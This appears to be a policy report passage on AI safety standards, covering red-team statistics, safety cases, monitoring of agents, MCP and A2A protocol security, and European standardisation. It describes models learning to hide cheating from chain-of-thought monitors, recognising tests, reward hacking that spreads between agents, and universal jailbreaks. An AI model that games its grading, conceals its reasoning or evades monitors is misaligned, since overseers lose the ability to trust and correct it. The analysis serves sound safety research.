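Safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter requests and answers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Red teams then test these safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the model anyway. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with AISI and its US counterpart on such tests in 2025. According to AISI's *How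 we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work helps companies find and fix weaknesses.

Cyberattacks are hard for filters to block because attackers and defenders make the same requests. A company's engineer trying to fix a login page and a thief trying to break in may both ask the model to find the page's flaw, and a strict filter blocks both requests.

Suppose the red team in the example makes 300 independent attempts to get past the filter, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the trial therefore rules out only success rates above about 1%. A criminal who made 100 attempts with a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To rule out success rates above 0.01%, the red team would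 need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Three hundred variations on ten tricks provide much less evidence than 300 different tricks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and reported that it worked against the best-defended systems. Once someone finds such a method, an attacker's chance of success may rise suddenly from near zero to near certainty.

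Several safeguards together can work better than a filter alone. If each attempt to get past the filter has a 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after ten attempts, someone with one account has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. Someone who can open 50 accounts still has a chance above 99%, so the rule is useful only if the developer also checks who its customers are.

#### The safety case and the release decision

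A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide one into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In the example, the developer would have to support at least these claims before a public release:

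| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't take over a company network | It succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts | False |
| The filter prevents criminals from using this ability | 300 failed attempts by a red team | Too weak, since criminals can try thousands of times |
| The developer can keep criminals from opening accounts | Email verification | Too weak |
| Nobody can steal the weights | An audit and a limit on outgoing data | Reasonable for criminal gangs, doubtful for foreign governments |

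The case for public release fails, but a case for limited release might succeed. If the developer gave access only to 50 security firms whose identities it had checked, the weak filter would matter much less, and the firms could use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone else had it. The remaining risk would come from theft of the weights, a hacked customer or a dishonest employee. Deciding whether that risk is acceptable involves values as well as evidence, and the developer shouldn't decide alone.

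A safety case lets a critic see which step of the argument is weakest. But its writers usually want the project to go ahead, and they may look only for supporting evidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A standard should therefore require somebody outside the project to try to refute the case.

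Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume engineers designed a system to a specification and that it stays the same until somebody changes the design. But developers discover an AI model's abilities after training, and a hospital or bank that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. A safety case for AI should therefore name the exact version it covers and the changes that would invalidate the case.

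Some safety cases also rest on the claim that a model is no worse than an existing system. This is sensible when nobody can measure the absolute risk, but small increases can compound. If each release is allowed to add 5% to the risk of the one before, ten releases can raise the risk by 63%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would avoid this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would cover models that developers never release, like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

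### Controlling models during development

A release decision comes too late if an agent attacks someone during training. In October 2026 three parts of the US government published ten voluntary practices for this stage. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where most documents say AI. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

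Under the practices, developers should give agents only the access their task requires, limit communication between agents, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway and prepare ways to stop agents quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their setup. After an incident, they should verify that the containment works before the agents resume. Most of this is ordinary computer security, except that the possible intruder is an agent already working inside the system, and it may be faster than the people guarding it.

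An inspector could check many of these measures directly, by looking at what the gateway allows or asking staff to stop an agent during a drill. Such checks can show that a control exists and worked once, but not that it would stop an agent that found a route nobody had considered.

#### Monitoring

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, and often the reasoning that model writes while working, and can block an action or alert a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

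The US agencies recommend testing the monitors too. A developer could plant 100 forbidden actions in an agent's records and count how many the monitor catches, which gives a rough estimate of how well it detects actions of that kind. But a capable model might hide its misconduct better than the staff who wrote the test, so AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier companies.

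AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability may be declining. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening across AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than AISI had expected. A required monitor could therefore provide less protection over time, so a standard would have to require regular tests of how much the monitor catches.

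#### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers can also make monitoring less effective by how they train a model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still often cheated but had learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

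This likely happens because a model that loses reward when it writes that it is taking a shortcut can avoid the penalty by either no longer taking shortcuts or no longer writing about them. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. After the penalty is introduced, it takes shortcuts in 35 tasks and mentions only 5. A monitor that relies on the reasoning would report a fall from 30 to 5, even though hidden shortcuts had tripled from 10 to 30.

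This finding could be the basis for a shared rule under which developers would not reward or penalise the reasoning that their monitors read, and would report any training run in which they did so by mistake. An auditor could check much of this from the training code and records without judging whether the model was honest. The rule would also help competitors trust each other, because without it, a company that trained its model to write harmless-looking reasoning would appear safer than one that didn't.

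One experiment on coding tasks is limited evidence, and other models may respond differently. The rule also wouldn't guarantee honest reasoning, since rewarding good final answers may also affect the reasoning a model writes before them. It would become irrelevant if developers switched to models that don't reason in readable text. But the rule is justified now, with a date for reviewing it, because it places little burden on developers and the harm it prevents is hard to detect afterwards.

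#### Incident reports

The US agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's rules, controls or security. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. Under these definitions, the unauthorised communication that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, would probably have counted as an incident.

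The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in an email. This separates two problems with different remedies, but a company that reported only control incidents would omit many of the harms that users of AI agents face. A complete standard needs a category for each problem.

Incident reports can show that the same fault has occurred at several companies. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked improved sharing of incidents and other security information second in importance. But a company can report only what it notices, so the company with the best monitoring may appear to have the worst record. Reports should therefore include how long agents ran and how closely the company watched them. They also need a common scale of severity, which the US agencies leave for future work.

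All ten US practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. The UK committee found no mandatory incident reporting in Britain either. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises to look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

### Measurement is the hardest part

Almost every requirement above depends on a measurement. If the measurement is poor, an unsafe developer can meet the standard or a safe one can fail it.

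#### Worn-out tests

Tests lose their value as models improve. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the cyber tasks that models could complete rose from apprentice level in 2023 to expert level in 2025. Every leading model would now get nearly full marks on an apprentice-level test, so the scores wouldn't distinguish capable attackers from exceptional ones. A published test may also have been in the models' training data. A standard that names a particular test will therefore soon be outdated. The standard could instead require a test that the best available model still partly fails, including some tasks that the developers have never seen.

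*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Of these, 81% covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a list of requests that a model should refuse. Such tests are useful for checking that an old fault hasn't returned, but they can't reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of. Only about a third of the benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out.

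#### Unreported uncertainty

In the same review, 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without a confidence interval. Many of the benchmarks test for bias or offensive language, so these figures may not describe the private cyber tests that developers and governments run. But relying on a pass or fail rate without a confidence interval would be a problem for any threshold.

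Suppose the model in the example had succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts instead of 12. Its score of 35% is below the threshold of half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 59%. The developer could say the model hadn't reached the threshold, but a critic could reply that 20 attempts were too few to tell. A standard has to specify in advance how to treat such a result. A cautious standard would treat the threshold as crossed until the whole interval was below half. With 35 successes in 100 attempts, the upper end would be 45%, and the developer could reasonably continue. This rule also gives developers a reason to run more tests, whereas a rule based on the score alone lets them stop when they like the result.

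Pass rates also ignore how often people make a request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their data on one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, the model refused 97.8% of requests in the self-harm category and 80.6% in the category for violence and extremism. The second kind of request was about 16 times as common. By their formula, the model would let through about 1 self-harm request and 153 violent or extremist ones per 100,000 queries. (The paper prints a higher figure for violence, which doesn't match its own formula.)

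Even that doesn't measure harm, because one answer that helped shut down a hospital would matter more than thousands of unpleasant ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels used.

#### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI agent may be able to detect that it is being tested. AISI ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and one of the human operators, and it reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

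This doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently elsewhere. But a model that recognised a test could behave well only while someone was watching. In that case, 30,000 clean attempts would provide no more reassurance than 300, because more trials reduce random error but not this kind of bias.

Testers can make their environments more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work. They can also examine the model's internals for signs that it detects a test, though these methods are still at an early stage. Until they improve, a standard should give more weight to limits on what the model can access than to good behaviour in tests, because a blocked network connection works whether or not the model detects a test.

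Agreement on methods is growing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Common methods would let two laboratories compare their results, but both could still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Outcomes or methods?

Many engineers would prefer a standard to state the result and leave the method to the developer. In the cyber example, it might require that a public release not give criminals substantial new help, without prescribing filters or identity checks. Developers know their systems better than a committee does, and methods change quickly. A standard from 2024 that required a particular filter might have kept companies paying for it long after attackers learned to defeat it. The steamboat law that prescribed a failed safety device is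 an old example of the same mistake.

A required outcome is useful only if somebody can check it. Engineers can check that a robot stops within 0.3 seconds, but nobody can check that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. A developer might miss that target by a wide margin and still look safe for years. A standard that required such a figure would mostly produce confident estimates that nobody could verify. It is much easier to check that a company monitored its tests or kept the model's reasoning out of the rewards used in training.

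The Hugging Face intrusion supports setting specific duties. Under a general duty to prevent harm, OpenAI could still have judged that its tests were safe enough without the monitor it already had. A specific duty to run the monitor would have left less room for that error.

Following the right methods can also become a ritual, as it did with the Nimrod. So whether a standard prescribes outcomes or methods should depend on what people can measure. Testers can measure hacking ability fairly well, so a standard can set the outcome and let developers decide how to achieve it. For loss of control, which people can't measure well, it should require precautions people currently have reason to trust: restricted access, tested monitors, untouched reasoning and an outside challenge to the safety case.

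The EU code lists security measures but sensibly lets a developer replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective, so that the list doesn't block better ideas. The developer has to show that the alternative works, which is easier for a filter or a lock than for a new theory of why its model is trustworthy.

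## Do common protocols for AI agents make them safer?

An AI agent can act only through the systems it can reach, so limits on its access protect people even when nobody can tell whether its model is trustworthy. Two protocols now shape much of that access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, and they may belong to different companies. Both replace custom links with a common message format, as VDA 5050 does for warehouse robots.

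A common protocol could make agents safer if it came with common limits on what they can do, or more dangerous if it only let more agents reach more systems. So far, the protocols have standardised how agents connect much more fully than they have standardised those limits.

### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, that June. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back the protocol, including direct competitors, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

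Neither protocol is a formal international standard. A group of core maintainers decides which proposals enter the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to a November 2026 post on the MCP blog, new versions will appear every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

MCP is widely used. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads have grown fourfold since the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems repeatedly download the same kit. A better sign is that agents now make nearly 20% of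 monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, according to its comment in the release announcement.

The evidence that A2A is widely used is weaker, since an organisation can back a protocol without using it much. But Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside other companies' apps, which could bring the protocol to a very large number of people.

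### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for at most €600. The airline offers its booking system through MCP, and a hotel group has a booking agent that uses A2A.

1. **Discovery.** The assistant's software asks the airline's server for a list of tools. The server returns a name, a description and the necessary inputs for each one, such as a tool for searching flights and another for booking them. The hotel group's agent publishes an agent card, which describes what it can do and how to reach it.
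2. **Permission.** The airline's server refuses to open the traveller's account and points the assistant to a login service. The traveller logs in and approves certain permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key.
3. **Request.** The assistant's language model chooses a tool and fills in the dates and destination. It gives the hotel agent a whole task instead: find two nights near the city centre for under €250.
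4. **Result.** The airline's server returns a list of flights. When the assistant tries to book one, the server can reply that it needs more input, for example whether the traveller accepts a fare with no refund. The assistant puts the question to the traveller and sends the request again with the answer.
5. **Record.** The assistant, the airline and the hotel group may each keep a log. Nobody has to keep a record of the whole trip.

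The current version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, changed how servers request more input in the fourth step. Servers used to hold a connection open while they waited for an answer. Each request is now self-contained, so any of the airline's computers can handle it. Supabase, a database company, expects the change to let its tools check with a user before running a query that would delete data.

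The assistant can easily exceed the traveller's €600 limit. A permission to make bookings may not include a maximum price, and the airline and the hotel group each know only their own part of the bill. If the assistant's model doesn't keep track of the total, both companies may process valid requests that add up to €900. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with a separate protocol for authorising payments, which could include such a limit.

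Delegation also hides part of the work from the assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A doesn't describe what the other company's agent does inside its own system. The hotel agent might pass the traveller's details to a third company, and the assistant would receive only the finished booking.

### Which safety functions exist today

A protocol could support several safety functions: proof of who is acting, permissions that are limited and easy to withdraw, common logs, human approval and a way to stop the agent. MCP's specification recommends most of these but doesn't require them.

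| Function | Status in the July 2026 version of MCP |
|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | Agents and servers should name themselves, but a name proves nothing |
| Limited permissions | The common login system is optional. Where a server uses it, each token must work for that server only, and agents should request no more access than they need |
| Revocable permissions | Servers that use the login system must refuse expired or invalid tokens. US officials found no required rules for revocation in the previous version |
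| Common logs | Software that connects agents to tools should log their use. No complete audit format is required |
| Human approval | A person should always be able to refuse an action |
| Stop signal | Optional, and only for single requests. No signal stops a whole agent |

#### Identity and permissions

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login system optional. This is reasonable for a server that only gives out weather forecasts, but a developer can later connect the same server to customers' addresses and forget to add a login. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to have "proper access controls", but that phrase is too vague for an inspector to test.

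A2A's stable version added signed agent cards, though signing is optional. A signature lets the assistant check that the card came from the hotel group and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the hotel's agent is honest or competent. Website certificates have the same limit, since a fraudulent shop can have a valid one.

Narrow permissions do more to limit harm, because they work even if the agent has misunderstood its task or come under someone else's control. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May, describes a case in which users of a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave the tool access to everything in their accounts. A compromised tool could then copy private code to a public page without the owner noticing. If each user had given it access only to the project the agent was working on, their other private code would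 have stayed private.

#### Human approval

Approval works only if people pay attention to what they approve. If the assistant makes 40 requests while planning the trip and asks about every one, the traveller will soon click "yes" without reading. It makes more sense to ask about the two payments and let the 38 searches go through. MCP recommends confirmation for sensitive operations but lets each developer decide which ones are sensitive.

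The NSA also points out that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without asking again. A hotel search tool that was harmless when the traveller approved it might later start reading their messages. Requiring new approval for any new power would prevent much of this, and software could enforce the rule by comparing the server's old and new lists of tools. That comparison wouldn't catch a server that kept the same list but changed what the tools do.

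Some agents also work at night or with no particular user. Under a draft MCP extension for sending files, when no person is there, a transfer may go ahead only if the agent's written policy allows it. This check is automated, so it should not count as human approval.

#### Logs

According to the changelog for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), new software should no longer use MCP's own logging feature, which the maintainers plan to remove. The same version documents a common way to attach a tracking number to requests. If the traveller's assistant and the airline both recorded that number, an investigator could match their logs, but the protocol doesn't require either to record it.

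The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source add-on that checks every tool request against a written policy inside protected hardware, then produces a signed record that anyone can verify. The record would show that the airline request complied with the policy, but not that the policy was good. Someone with physical access to the machine might also defeat the hardware's protection.

#### Stopping an agent

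Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers only single requests, and it allows a server to ignore a cancellation message if it can't cancel the work. A message that arrives after the airline has issued the ticket has no effect. A2A also lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but it doesn't guarantee that the task will stop, so the hotel agent may keep working after the traveller closes the assistant.

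As with warehouse robots, a message over a network is a poor emergency stop. Withdrawing the agent's tokens is more dependable, because every server that checks them will then refuse the agent's requests, whether or not the agent cooperates. How fast this works depends on how quickly servers are notified of the withdrawal. If a token lasts an hour and the airline's server checks only its expiry time, a runaway agent could keep booking flights for up to an hour. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to five minutes but add traffic to the login service.

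A common protocol does give companies one useful place to intervene. Since July, web requests under MCP have named the tool in a header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. A company with 500 agents could therefore block a faulty payment tool at a single gateway. With 20 kinds of custom connection, it might have to block the tool 20 times.

### Weaknesses in servers already in use

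The news site Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers exposed to the network with no authentication or encryption, which left 1,402 tools open to anyone. It also reports that BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found that 36.7%, or about 2,600, might have a flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider use a server to reach systems it should protect.

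Both figures come from companies that sell security products. Trend Micro's count has no total to compare it with, and some of the exposed tools may have been harmless experiments. BlueRock's figure covers potential flaws, and its scan may have included servers that few people use. Still, if even a quarter of the potential flaws BlueRock found were real, more than 600 servers would have the flaw.

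MCP's login system is optional, which makes it easier to publish a server without one, so a stricter specification might have prevented some of the 492 cases. Request forgery, however, was a problem in web software before MCP existed. Nobody has published a comparison with custom connections, which may be just as weak but are harder to find and count. The measurements show that many MCP servers are unsafe, but they don't show whether their owners would have built safer connections without MCP.

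The NSA reviewed MCP before the July release, and some of its criticisms are now out of date. Akamai, a security company, finds that the new version removes several old weaknesses, including one that let an attacker take over an existing session. It also warns that developers now have to build more of the protection themselves. SecurityWeek similarly says that the protocol itself hasn't become more vulnerable, but servers that use its new features have more to defend. If developers add those features faster than the safeguards, the average server could become less secure even though the specification has improved.

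### The US initiative on agent standards

On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched a programme to support common rules for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies
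- supporting open-source protocols that a wider community develops and maintains
- funding and carrying out research on the security and identity of agents

The programme is meant to promote adoption as much as safety. In its announcement, NIST describes a fragmented market as a threat to the use of agents and lists "cementing U.S. dominance" among the programme's purposes. These goals are compatible with safety up to a point, since companies won't give agents access to their accounts if they expect to lose money. But a rule that protected bystanders but made agents slower for customers would do less to promote adoption.

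NIST began by asking for advice. One request, which closed in March, covered threats to agents, human oversight, monitoring and incident handling, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In a separate paper on identity and authorisation, NIST asked how organisations can authenticate an agent and define what it may do. Pillsbury thinks that work may lead to a demonstration of how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents.

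That would be a sensible place to start. In the trip example, the airline needs to know that the assistant is acting for this traveller, that the traveller approved a booking and not a change of password, and that the approval still holds. Companies already solve parts of this problem for employees and ordinary software, but delegation is harder. If the hotel agent hands the task to a third agent, the third should have no more power than the traveller gave the first, and each company along the chain has to be able to check this.

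The consultancy Meta Intelligence reports that NIST plans to release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026, with a route to certification. NIST's launch announcement doesn't mention this profile. The consultancy also lists testing as one of the three pillars, which doesn't match NIST's own list. Companies shouldn't base their plans on the profile unless NIST confirms it.

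The ten practices NIST published with the NSA and CISA in October apply to developers training a model, not to a customer's assistant booking a flight. Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary guidance often influences purchasing rules and the expectations of financial regulators.

SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) quotes an executive at the security company Cobalt who welcomed the programme but warned that standards alone wouldn't prevent abuse, and called for continuous adversarial testing. Cobalt sells such tests, but the figures from deployed servers support the point.

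### When agents copy each other's cheating

Secure connections don't prevent agents from learning bad habits from each other. One such habit is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test how readily they learn it from each other.

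Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

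Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, and other models differed widely. When Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the file, cheating rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is encouraging because it means connected agents don't inevitably copy each other's cheating. But a company that lets its agents work with other companies' agents can't choose which models those companies use.

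#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

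On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and two programming problems can't show how often it would spread in bookings or accounting. The agents also shared a plain file instead of using MCP or A2A, so the experiments test the effect of seeing other agents' work, which the protocols make easier, rather than the protocols themselves.

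#### What reduced the copying

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. They could see from the label that the method was unacceptable, but they could also see from the code that it passed the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared file would stop this.

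Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Adding a note to the record that auditors had later overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting a mistake was much less effective than preventing it.

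### Does connection spread faults faster than controls contain them?

Whether common protocols make AI agents safer depends on how much faulty work is caught before other agents read it. Suppose six agents read each piece of work, and each has a 30% chance of copying a fault in it. One fault then produces 1.8 copies on average, and the fifth round of copying produces about 19 new ones. If a check removes half of all faulty work before anyone reads it, each fault produces only 0.9 copies on average, and the fault gradually dies out. In this example, any check that catches more than 44% of the faults is enough to stop the spread.

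If 100 agents read each piece of work instead of six, one fault produces 30 copies, and the check has to catch about 97% of them. Controls therefore need to be better when agents are more connected, and a control that was adequate for a small team may fail in a large one. The calculation doesn't account for agents reading several copies of the same fault, so it overstates growth once a fault is common, but it is a fair guide to whether a rare fault will spread widely.

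A flawed shared check can also mislead every agent that relies on it, much as a fault in a shared robot interface can stop a whole fleet. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty automated test produced the "accepted" label, and agents treated that label as permission. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to get fake proofs past the checker, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a library where other agents looked for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the group then cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

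Incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading among OpenAI agents through a message board in 2026. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted cheating agents more than it caused agents to cheat.

For now, when many agents read unchecked work, faults probably spread faster than controls contain them, because the agents read automatically and most of the controls are optional. Faults should be easier to contain in a task like the trip, where few agents learn from each other's results and a narrow permission limits the loss. Without a new protocol, companies can also limit how many agents read a result before someone has checked it.

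About 24% of the DeepMind agents raised alarms by auditing the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not remove a fake proof from the library. A protocol could send such alarms to a person or system with the power to withdraw the work and notify every agent that had already read it. Notifying those agents would require a log of what each agent had read.

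## Can standards be written as fast as AI changes?

European standards take much longer to write than the six months planned between versions of the Model Context Protocol. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The first of these standards gained legal effect in October 2026, about 41 months later.

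Whether standards can be written fast enough depends on what they contain. A rule that a named person must approve each release will still make sense in 2030, while a test of a model's hacking ability may be worthless within a year.

### From request to legal effect

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, went through five steps:

1. The Commission sent its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025.
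2. Experts wrote a draft in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The committee's adoption of the project appears in the September 2024 issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation.
3. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and closed on 22 January 2026. Anyone in a member country could comment, even without belonging to the national standards body.
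4. The national standards bodies voted on the final text. Voting closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Once they approve a European standard, they all have to adopt it nationally without changes.
5. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It can do this only if the standard has an "Annex Z", a table that matches its clauses to the requirements of the law.

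The public enquiry opened after 29 months, and the remaining steps took less than a year. Much of the early delay came before anyone had a project to work on. The committee also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, because of what ETUC calls the specificities of the European context. Writing them separately probably made them fit the law better, which protects the people an AI system affects rather than the company that makes it, but it required more original drafting.

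CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). That October they adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

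Skipping the vote may save only a few months. EN 18286 did go to a vote, and voting ended four and a half months after the enquiry did. Skipping the vote can also leave flaws in the standard. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a test missed a whole class of faults, the standard could still gain legal effect with that gap, unless the Commission objected.

The Commission now checks each draft before the public enquiry instead of waiting for a finished standard, a less dramatic change that may help more. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that when the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, it found so many problems that the drafters began a full rewrite. Finding those problems after a vote would have wasted many more months.

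### Which standards are ready

In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard with legal effect. The table combines its status with the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, and with later notices in *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
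|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | First part sent to public enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development after the rewrite |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
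| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 44 from the international AI committee. But many of these are reports or definitions, which are easier to agree on than requirements that affect whether a product is legal.

The plan has also changed. In December 2025, prEN 18229 had two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed three parts, none of which covered accuracy or robustness. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for companies from that same month, still showed the two-part version. A company that prepared early could have organised its work around the old structure.

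The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Developers of those models have a code of practice instead.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees there have been, according to the AI standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting. A committee that large needs time to reach consensus, and the risk management draft alone drew more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

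The Commission mainly blames a shortage of technical expertise. ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standards bodies, reports that some participants didn't understand what they were supposed to write, and complains of obfuscation and inefficient management. ANEC sits on the committee, so it has seen the work first-hand but has also been a party to the arguments. Three features of AI would have slowed even a well-run committee.

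#### Few agreed tests

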